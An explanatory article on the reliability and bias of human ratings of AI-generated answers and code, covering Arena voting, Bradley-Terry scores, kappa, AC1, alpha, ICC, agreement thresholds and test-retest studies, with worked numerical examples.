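# Reliability and bias in human ratings of AI-generated code and answers

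## What a human rating of an AI output measures

In a human rating of an AI output, a person (the rater) judges how good an AI-generated answer or piece of code (the output) is, either on its own or compared with another. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these ratings in very large numbers. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but it has no comparable check for whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible, so the companies ask people. Much of what researchers know about how far to trust such ratings comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as ability or attitude.

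### The rating task

Human raters are usually asked to compare outputs. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a simple version of this task on Arena, a public website that was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, such as a question about why a script runs out of memory, and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor reads them, may continue the conversation, and then votes for one of the answers, declares a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the visitor knows the names do not count towards the rankings.

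Raters who work for a developer see a similar screen with more on it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows an early Anthropic interface in which the rater talks to the model, chooses between two possible replies and can add notes or a score for the whole conversation. Paid raters also get written instructions, often long ones, that set priorities and cover awkward cases. Many interfaces ask how strong the preference is as well as which reply is better. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Both scales record a preference, but developers often discard its strength afterwards. Lambert notes that even the eight-point answers became an A-or-B signal for training.

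A preference judgement records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. The choice is relative, so the preferred answer need not be correct, as Lambert points out. If both answers are wrong, the rater picks whichever is less wrong, clearer, or more polite.

### Who the raters are

Some raters are crowd workers, who pick up small tasks through online platforms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety and performance report released with the model) has a section on them. It lists their work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

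Others are contractors, and the companies that recruit them increasingly look for professional knowledge. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people in this better-paid tier as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. According to Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, and some of its other projects involve more than ten thousand. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a rater of Google's AI products, interviewed by the Guardian, who had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each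 within ten minutes.

The remaining raters are unpaid ordinary users. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two replies and asked which they preferred. Arena's voters range from students and enthusiasts to developers and researchers. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

### From choices to scores

Developers use preference judgements to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which output people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use preference judgements to rank finished models against each other, as Arena does on its public leaderboard. The same votes can serve both purposes. Arena's *How It Works* says that visitors' votes shape the leaderboard and that the company passes some of their feedback to model developers.

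Both uses need a way to turn a pile of choices into scores. The standard one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which the platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), took up for its rankings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point, 88 per cent if A leads by two, and 95 per cent if A leads by three. Adding ten points to every score would leave these chances the same, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

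In practice, the formula is used in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. Suppose raters prefer A to B in 75 comparisons out of 100, and B to C two times in three. The odds for A over B are three to one, so the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The gap between B and C is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The gap between A and C is then 1.79, and the formula predicts that raters would prefer A to C about 86 per cent of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. A leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of models even when raters have seldom compared most pairs of them. With real votes the gaps never add up this neatly, so a program looks for the set of scores that makes the observed choices most probable.

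A leaderboard score summarises a model's record over many prompts, while a reward model scores a single output. In both cases, the formula treats disagreement between raters as chance and has no term for a mistake they share, so if raters reliably favour confident answers, those answers get high scores.

### True quality, systematic error and random error

A simple equation from psychometrics helps to keep these influences apart:

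observed rating = true quality + systematic error + random error

Suppose a rater scores an answer that deserves a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The answer is smoothly written, which raises most readers' opinion of it by a point. This rater also skims past a useful example and takes off half a point, so the observed rating is 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5. The extra point is systematic error because other raters would tend to add it too, both to this answer and to other smoothly written ones. The missing half point is random error, since on another day the rater could just as easily have added half a point.

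Random error and bias are both common in human ratings. People who rate the same item twice within a short time often change their minds, and ratings near the middle of a scale vary more than those at the ends. This inconsistency is mostly random error. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 65 per cent of users changed their ratings. Raters also mistake fluency for accuracy, which is a cognitive bias, a systematic error of judgement that pushes many raters the same way. Elangovan and colleagues attribute it to text feeling true when it is easy to read.

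A single rater can also introduce systematic error. One contractor told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they either chose at random or picked the worst output on purpose. If 70 per cent of honest raters would choose the better of two outputs, and a tenth of all raters choose at random, the share who choose the better one falls to 68 per cent. If that tenth instead pick whichever output they think is worse, it falls to 66 per cent. Most raters still choose the better output in both cases, so the contractor's doubt that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating was reasonable, as long as few others did the same. Milder stable habits of one rater, such as harshness, are called rater effects.

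### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between outputs rather than error. Validity is whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure, such as correctness or helpfulness. Psychometricians call this intended quality the construct. *Reliability*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with a thermometer whose readings are perfectly consistent but always two degrees too high.

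Human raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, if five raters compare ten pairs of answers to tax questions and all choose the longer answer in every pair, any coefficient of agreement, such as kappa, would be perfect. But if the shorter answer is correct in four of the pairs, all five raters are wrong on those four. Detecting the errors requires checking the answers against a source other than the ratings, such as a tax adviser or the text of the law.

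Whether the five raters made an error depends on what the study was meant to measure. If it was meant to measure which answer people like, their votes may be entirely valid for that purpose, though not as a measure of correctness. If a study asks which answer is "better" without saying in what respect, its results will be hard to interpret however well the raters agree.

Agreement statistics miss errors of this sort because they can only separate what raters have in common from what they don't, so they can't distinguish a shared bias from a shared response to quality. Suppose the ratings of a large set of answers have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 2.0, of which 1.0 comes from quality, 0.5 from a shared preference for longer answers, and 0.5 from random error, all independent of each other. The agreement between raters will suggest a reliability of 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, because the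 answers really do differ in length and every rater responds to that difference, but quality accounts for only half of the variance.

### What more raters can remove

Averaging more ratings reduces random error but not the effect of length. In the example above, averaging over ten raters cuts the random part of the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and raises apparent reliability to 0.97. The part that comes from length stays at 0.5, so the share that comes from quality rises only to 0.65. That share could not exceed two thirds, however many raters were added.

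Adding raters can make a majority vote less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each rater independently has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the better output, a majority of five is right 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 about 98 per cent. But if the worse output is longer and more polished, so that each rater has only a 40 per cent chance, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 only 15 per cent.

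Arena's records show a shift shared across voters. To rule out changes in the models themselves, Chen and colleagues compared only fixed versions. They used 1.26 million votes that visitors had cast between May 2023 and August 2024 without knowing the models' names. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1 per cent. As far as they could measure, harder prompts did not explain the rise. A changing pool of voters did not explain it either, because the rise also appeared within the same voters over time. Voters had either raised their standard or begun to notice flaws that had always been there. The votes do not show which, so the later voters were not necessarily mistaken. But a "both are bad" vote from 2024 does not mean the same as one from 2023, and the large number of votes did not cancel the drift because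 voters shifted in the same direction.

Raters' choices between the two models were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is a good argument for asking raters to compare outputs rather than grade them one by one. The comparisons could still contain an error that raters share, since a constant preference for long answers would also produce no trend.

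### Practice and knowledge

Raters can make mistakes because they have not practised the task or because they do not know the subject, and people often call both kinds of rater "unqualified". Elangovan and colleagues list unclear guidelines and unsuitable raters as separate causes of inconsistency. They illustrate unclear guidelines with a borrowed example, the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters who all know what a dog is will still disagree about a toy dog, a wolf, or a tail at the edge of the picture until somebody tells them how to treat such cases.

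An untrained rater here means one who has not practiced the rating task with feedback. A pharmacist on the first day of a rating job is untrained in this sense. She will spot a dangerous dose at once, but she has to guess how much a clumsy explanation should count against a correct answer, or how large a difference deserves "much better", and another pharmacist will guess differently. A lay rater with months of practice applies the instructions the same way every time but misses the dose. His equally experienced colleagues probably miss it too, because they also lack the knowledge to spot it and rely on the same clues, such as how assured the answer sounds. The lay raters may well agree with each other more than the pharmacists do.

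Recruiting experts therefore solves only part of the problem. Mercor told Cox that it hires contractors for their "expertise and judgement", but what happens after hiring also matters. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists inadequate training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among the working conditions of data workers in the United States. Arena's voters get no training. They know better than anyone what they wanted because they wrote the prompt, but many of them asked because they did not know the answer.

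## Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs that two raters judge the same way. If they choose the same answer in 70 of 100 pairs, their agreement is 70 per cent. This figure is worth reporting but hard to interpret alone, because two raters who ignored the outputs would also agree on many of them.

How often two raters agree by chance depends on how often each gives each verdict. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, calculate this for two raters whose verdicts are unrelated. If both accept half of the outputs, they will agree on 50 per cent of them by chance. If both accept 70 per cent, they will agree on 58 per cent, and if both accept 90 per cent, they will agree on 82 per cent. Acceptance rates also limit how low agreement can go. Two raters who each reject 10 outputs out of 100 can disagree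 on at most 20, so their agreement can't fall below 80 per cent even if they never reject the same output. An agreement rate of 80 per cent, which is respectable when verdicts split evenly, is therefore the lowest possible when each rater accepts 90 per cent of the outputs.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, counts agreement from the level that luck would produce. Call the observed agreement Po and the agreement expected by chance Pe. The most that raters could gain over chance is 1 − Pe, and what they did gain is Po − Pe. Kappa is the second quantity as a share of the first:

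κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Suppose two raters each compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.70. Each chose A 55 times. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both would choose B with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.505. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.39. This means that the raters achieved 39 per cent of the possible improvement over the roughly 50 matches expected by chance.

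A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. A negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance, which can happen if one of them read the scale backwards.

The word "chance" can mislead here. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, Pe comes from a model of how raters would behave if their judgements were unrelated, rather than from observation. Cohen's model assumes that each rater keeps their own habits, such as choosing A 55 per cent of the time, but that the two raters choose independently. A Pe of 0.505 means that the raters would agree on about half of the pairs under this model, not that they guessed on half of them.

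Because Pe depends on the labels, the same choices can give different kappas. Suppose two raters compare models X and Y on 100 prompts. Both prefer X on 85 prompts and both prefer Y on 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater preferring X on 5 of them. If the analyst labels each choice by model, each rater chose X 90 times, so Pe is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. If the analyst labels each choice by its place on the screen, and X appeared on the left for half of the prompts, Pe is about 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The first kappa measures whether the raters agree about which prompts are exceptions to their general preference for X, while the second measures whether they pick the same answer from two unnamed ones. Both measures are sensible, but a study needs to make clear which one it reports.

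### When raters accept almost everything

Kappa gives its strangest results when one verdict is much more common than the other, which often happens with code because a good model's answers mostly work. Suppose two raters check 100 code answers. Both accept 88, both reject 2, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90 per cent, but each accepts 93, so Pe is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87 and kappa is only 0.23. The two raters who agreed on only 70 of their 100 pairs of answers had a higher kappa, 0.39.

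Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem, and some prefer AC1, a coefficient that Kilem Gwet introduced in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some outputs and guess on the others with even odds. Nobody can see which verdicts are guesses, so he estimated their share from how evenly the verdicts split. If π is the raters' average acceptance rate, the estimated share is 4π(1 − π), which equals 1 for an even split and approaches 0 as the verdicts become unanimous. Guesses match half the time, so the estimated chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). In the code example, this is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

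Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue that researchers might always do well to use AC1. Three raters classified 57 clinical trials by whether each had assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. All three agreed on 84 per cent of the trials, and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was 0.04.

The counts behind these numbers explain the gap. One rater put all 57 trials in the "individual" category. The other two labelled 4 and 6 trials "community", and the totals imply that they agreed on only one of these. Kappa between a rater who always gives the same label and any other rater is always zero, because you learn nothing about an output from that rater's label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets in which one rater chose the more common label every time, while AC1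 and raw agreement stayed high.

A near-zero kappa can therefore occur because nearly all the outputs deserve the same verdict, or because the raters can't tell the outputs apart. AC1 tends to hide the second problem. Its formula assumes that raters who nearly always give the same verdict are confident, but a rater who can't find bugs will also accept nearly everything. In the data of Zec and colleagues, for example, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa 0.23 for the design of the trials, and they suggest that the raters lacked the expertise to distinguish the rarer designs from the common one.

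Vach and Gerke extend the objection with an example of two raters who each accept 90 of 100 outputs and never reject the same one. Their agreement is 80 per cent, the lowest possible at those acceptance rates, and kappa is −0.11, yet AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also show that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is actually the rate at which two unrelated raters with the same habits would disagree. At the same level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more lopsided, whereas kappa falls. They conclude that AC1 measures something different from kappa and can't replace it.

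This seems right, and it means neither coefficient is enough alone. In the code example, a second rater would confirm the first rater's verdict 90 per cent of the time. The kappa of 0.23 means the two raters were only a little better at singling out the same bad answers than two independent raters with the same acceptance rates would be. AC1 is the agreement left after removing chance matches, if Gwet's assumption about guessing holds. The four counts are more informative than any of these numbers. When one rater accepted an answer, the other did too 95 per cent of the time (88 out of 93). What matters for a study meant to catch faulty code is agreement on rejections, and when one rater rejected an answer, the other agreed only 29 per cent of the time (2 out of 7).

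Rare verdicts also make kappa imprecise. By a common approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the answer comparisons runs from about 0.21 to 0.58. For the code answers, with the same number of outputs, it runs from about −0.22 to 0.68, a range that includes both worse-than-chance and substantial agreement. A study can make kappa more precise by having raters judge more of the outputs that are likely to fail, but it should then report how it selected them, because the selection itself changes kappa.

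### Ordered scales, many raters and numerical scores

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, even though two raters who differ by one step on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" nearly agree. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, penalises disagreements more the further apart the ratings are. The penalty is proportional to the distance with linear weights and to its square with quadratic weights.

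Suppose four raters each judge the same 100 comparisons, choosing A 40 times, a tie 20 times and B 40 times. Ana and Ben agree on 68 comparisons, and on the other 32 one of them calls a tie while the other picks A or B. Carla and Dev also agree on 68, but on the other 32 they pick opposite answers. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 for both pairs of raters. Quadratic weighting gives a one-step difference a penalty of 1 and a two-step difference a penalty of 4, so the average penalty expected by chance is 1.6. Ana and Ben's average penalty is 0.32, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 0.32/1.6 = 0.80. Carla and Dev's average penalty is 1.28, so their weighted kappa is 0.20.

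The weights have to suit how the data will be used. On an eight-point scale, the fourth and fifth points are adjacent but favour different answers. Quadratic weights give two raters who choose these points 98 per cent of the credit for full agreement. But developers often reduce every rating to A or B, which turns these two ratings into opposite labels in the training data. In that case, the analyst should compute agreement on the reduced labels.

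With more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over all pairs of raters, but it requires the same number of ratings for each output. Rating projects seldom manage this. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

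In Krippendorff's alpha, Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole set, whichever outputs they belong to. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, such as same-or-different for labels or squared distance for scores. An output with five ratings contributes all the comparisons among those five, and an output with one rating contributes none. Because alpha can handle different types of ratings and different numbers of ratings per output, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) propose it as the standard reliability measure in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*.

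Alpha also penalizes raters more than Cohen's kappa does for using labels at different rates. Suppose a lenient rater accepts 80 of 100 outputs and a strict one accepts 40, all of them among the lenient rater's 80. They agree on 60. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own acceptance rate, which gives a score of 0.29. Alpha calculates it from their pooled verdicts, so the difference in their standards lowers the score to 0.17. The two measures nearly coincide only when one rater uses each label about as often as the other does, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes them as equivalent for two raters with complete data.

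For numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 7, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs. It has several forms, which can give very different results. Suppose one rater gives five answers the scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The second rater is always one point harsher, which lowers the ICC for absolute agreement to 0.83 but leaves the ICC for consistency at 1. This harshness doesn't affect the ranking if both raters score every answer, but it does if they score different answers, and the study should then report absolute agreement.

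Researchers also choose whether to report the reliability of a single rater or of an average across raters. An ICC of 0.50 for single ratings becomes 0.80 for the average of four raters, so readers can't tell whether the data are mediocre or good unless the report states which one it uses.

The ICC has its own version of the prevalence problem, because it depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. If the raters' errors have a variance of 0.25 and the quality of the outputs has a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If the same raters make errors of the same size on outputs whose quality has a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.50. An ICC from a study that mixed weak and strong models will therefore be higher than one from a study that used only the best models, even if the raters were equally accurate. The Stanford chapter *Reliability* notes that quadratic weighted kappa estimates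 the ICC, so it also depends on the outputs.

| Data | Suitable coefficient | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered labels (A or B, accept or reject) | Cohen's kappa | Percentage agreement and the table of counts |
| Two raters, one verdict very common | Cohen's kappa and AC1 | Agreement on each verdict separately |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa | The weights |
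| Three or more raters, unordered labels, equal number of ratings per output | Fleiss' kappa | How often raters use each label |
| Any number of raters, missing ratings, any scale | Krippendorff's alpha | The measure of disagreement |
| Numerical scores | ICC | Consistency or absolute agreement; one rater or an average |

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers use a table from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, to judge whether an agreement coefficient is good enough. In this table, a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these boundaries "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful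 or none.

That example is a good reason to be wary of the verbal labels. The neurologists agreed on the class of only 43 per cent of the patients from Winnipeg and 48 per cent of those from New Orleans, yet the counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, which are both labelled "fair".

The other common rule accepts data with a reliability of 0.80 or more and tolerates values down to 0.667. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.80 threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 remark about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. He had observed that correlations between two coded variables tended to be insignificant when coding reliability was below 0.80. Researchers in computational linguistics later applied the rule to kappa and to the quite different case of data for training models.

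Reidsma and Carletta tested whether the rule works there. They simulated a set of items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human error, and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned well even from data with a low kappa, and testing it against the corrupted labels understated how well it predicted the correct ones. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing against the corrupted labels overstated its performance. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.80 when the relationship between items and labels was the weakest they simulated. Whether a data set is usable therefore depends on what the raters disagree about, as well as on kappa.

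A fixed threshold also doesn't account for what is at stake. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.40 may be enough for ranking two models over thousands of prompts, where random errors average out, but far too low for deciding whether a particular program is safe to run. Verbal scales made for kappa also don't apply to other coefficients. On Landis and Koch's table, agreement between the two code raters above would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, even though both coefficients are calculated from the same 100 pairs of verdicts.

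### Agreement rates in practice

Raters who compare AI outputs have typically agreed about three times in four. In the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Raters who had supplied none of it agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. If the two answers appear in random order, so that chance agreement is about 50 per cent, these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

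Raters with professional knowledge do not necessarily agree more often. For GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of work tasks from dozens of occupations, OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare AI-made and human-made work in their own field. It reported that they agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used an unusually complete design in which 100 university students each judged the same 400 pairs of answers, for a total of 40,000 comparisons. Each pair contained one AI-generated answer and one real answer from a question-and-answer site or discussion forum. The students said which answer looked more like the work of a real user, and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

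Zhang and colleagues computed kappa on the second question for every pair of students and averaged the results. The average was 0.67 when the AI had answered from a plain prompt, 0.76 when it had also seen a real answer as an example, and 0.73 when a further step had removed its over-explained passages. They gave no overall figure. Since students did not overwhelmingly favour either side, these kappas imply that two students chose the same answer in roughly 84 to 89 per cent of cases.

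This rate is much higher than the earlier ones, and we can't tell why from the study. The students came from one university and all regularly used such sites, so they may have shared tastes that a broader group would not. The answers may also have differed more obviously than two outputs of similar models do. An average over 4,950 pairs can also hide a few students who agreed with nobody.

The students' majority choice depended on the question. For the answers from a plain prompt, the majority preferred one answer but judged the other more human-looking in 57 per cent of the pairs. A researcher who asked which answers people liked in order to learn which ones sound human would have obtained a kappa of 0.67 but the wrong result for most of these pairs.

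### Dropping disputed outputs

Many projects discard outputs that raters disagree on, or ask the raters to discuss them until they agree. There can be good reasons for doing either, but each step raises the agreement coefficient without making any rater more reliable.

The 100 pairs in the first example have 70 agreements, 30 disagreements and a kappa of 0.39. If the analyst drops 20 of the disputed pairs, 10 from each side, 80 pairs remain, with 70 agreements. Kappa rises to 0.75, and its verbal label changes from "fair" to "substantial". If the analyst drops all 30, kappa is 1.

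New raters would not reach these values on the remaining pairs. Suppose that 40 of the original 100 pairs had an obvious winner, and that the other 60 were so close that each rater guessed at random. Two raters would agree on all 40 obvious pairs and, by chance, on about 30 of the close ones. Removing the disputed pairs leaves these 70. Two new raters would agree on the 40 obvious pairs but on only about 15 of the 30 close ones. That is 55 of 70, or 79 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.57 rather than 1. Filtering makes the set somewhat easier, but most of the apparent improvement comes from keeping only the close pairs on which the first raters happened to agree.

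Removing raters who often differ from the majority has a similar effect. Some of these raters are careless, but others may be the only people who noticed an error, and without them the remaining raters will agree more and be wrong more often. A study should therefore report agreement from before any filtering or discussion, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* does, along with how many outputs and raters it removed and why.

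### Agreement from a shared bias

A bias that raters share also raises kappa, and can give worse raters a higher kappa than better ones. Suppose two lay raters compare pairs of programs. They can't follow the code, so each picks the program with more comments 95 per cent of the time. They will agree on about 90 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.81. If the program with more comments is the correct one in only half of the pairs, each rater is right 50 per cent of the time.

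Suppose two expert raters judge the same pairs, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68 per cent of the pairs, which gives a kappa of only 0.36. This level of agreement is customarily labelled "fair", while the lay raters' is "almost perfect", so a manager who chose raters by kappa would keep the lay raters.

Time pressure may also inflate agreement. James cites work suggesting that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements. Experts with similar training can also agree because they share the same blind spots.

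An analyst can find some biases by examining the pairs on which two raters disagree. If one rater chooses the longer answer in nearly all of these pairs, length is probably influencing at least one of the raters. A bias that both share equally won't show up in the disagreements, so the analyst also has to check some of the outputs on which the raters agreed, for example by running the programs.

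## Choosing a question that raters answer consistently

Two raters may disagree because they hold different opinions, or because neither has a settled opinion and their answers change from day to day. To find out which, a researcher can measure test-retest reliability by showing each rater the same pair of outputs again after a delay, without revealing the earlier choice, and counting how often the rater chooses the same output. When reliability is low, the question may be the problem, because raters have no opinion on the matter or aren't sure what the question means.

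### Asking the same rater twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI-generated answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model had received facts about the person for only one of the answers. Raters used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer as before in 51 (68.0 per cent). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9 per cent) where they had first rated one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6 per cent) where they had rated it "slightly better". In the remaining 24 pairs, they either switched to the other answer or chose "about the same".

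Across the whole study, raters chose "about the same" 18 per cent of the time. If their second answers had been unrelated to their first and otherwise split evenly, they would have chosen the same side again about 41 per cent of the time. So 68 per cent is clearly better than guessing, but the sample is too small to say much more. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 78 per cent. For the "slightly better" choices, the interval is 41 to 74 per cent, so those choices could have been guesses. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could plausibly be anything from −7 to 37 points. If anything, these intervals are too narrow, because the 75 judgements came from only ten people and one erratic rater could shift the result.

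The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs because they considered the slight preferences inconsistent. This precaution is reasonable, but it is based on 29 repeated judgements. Estimating a retest rate near 70 per cent to within five points takes about 320 repeats, preferably spread over many raters. Detecting a difference between two question wordings with retest rates of 70 and 60 per cent takes about 350 repeats of each.

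Having raters judge even a modest number of pairs twice helps researchers interpret agreement between raters. If all raters lean towards the same output in every pair but choose it only 80 per cent of the time, each will repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two different raters will also agree 68 per cent of the time, although their preferences are identical. Without the repeats, a researcher might attribute the 32 per cent disagreement to differences of opinion.

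The right delay is a compromise, because raters may remember their choices after an hour and their standards may have changed after several months. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), leaders of disability organisations scored AI-generated images of their communities from 1 to 5. One of them scored some of the images again six months later, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Most changes were by one point. In several examples the researchers examined, the rater had lowered a score after noticing a fault, such as a blindfold, that they had missed the first time. This rater had probably become better at the task, which no one could tell from a low retest figure alone.

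Raters can also be consistent in their own scores and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI-generated answers were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point out of five. Yet the raters disagreed more about whether two answers had the same meaning than about whether they had the same form. Researchers have run the same kind of test on people who grade student programs.

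### Answers without a preference behind them

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions at different times, many people's answers were almost unrelated from one interview to the next. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

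Psychologists found a related problem in people who do care about the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B yet put a higher value on B when asked to value each. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. If they looked up a stored preference instead, choosing and valuing would produce the same order.

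Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of training models on human ratings. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | Repeat the item later; the answers differ widely | Exclude it or give it less weight |
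| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning; the answers differ | Improve the question and interpret the answers with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstood the task or wasn't reading, or raters understand the question differently | Look for illogical scores on clear-cut outputs; compare groups of raters | Fix the question or screen the raters |
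| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | The answer holds over time and across wordings, and fits related answers | Use it |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, a public data set in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two very similar items, and in 136 of them (19.9 per cent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. This overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because in 71 of the 136 cases the prompt or, far more often, the reply differed, and a different reply may deserve a different score.

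Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed these down to 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers took to be a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, so the researchers inferred that the rater had constructed a preference from whichever thought came first. In one of the artefacts, the model had repeated the prompt, and the rater gave this reply scores of 1 and 47. In the case of the unsettled preference, the rater gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political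 statement.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how common each type is among ratings in general, because the researchers selected only cases in which the score had changed. The tests in the table didn't separate the types either, since all 44 cases are failed repetitions. The researchers sorted them largely by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such a reply. This partly explains why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving subjective questions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look just like a very unstable constructed preference.

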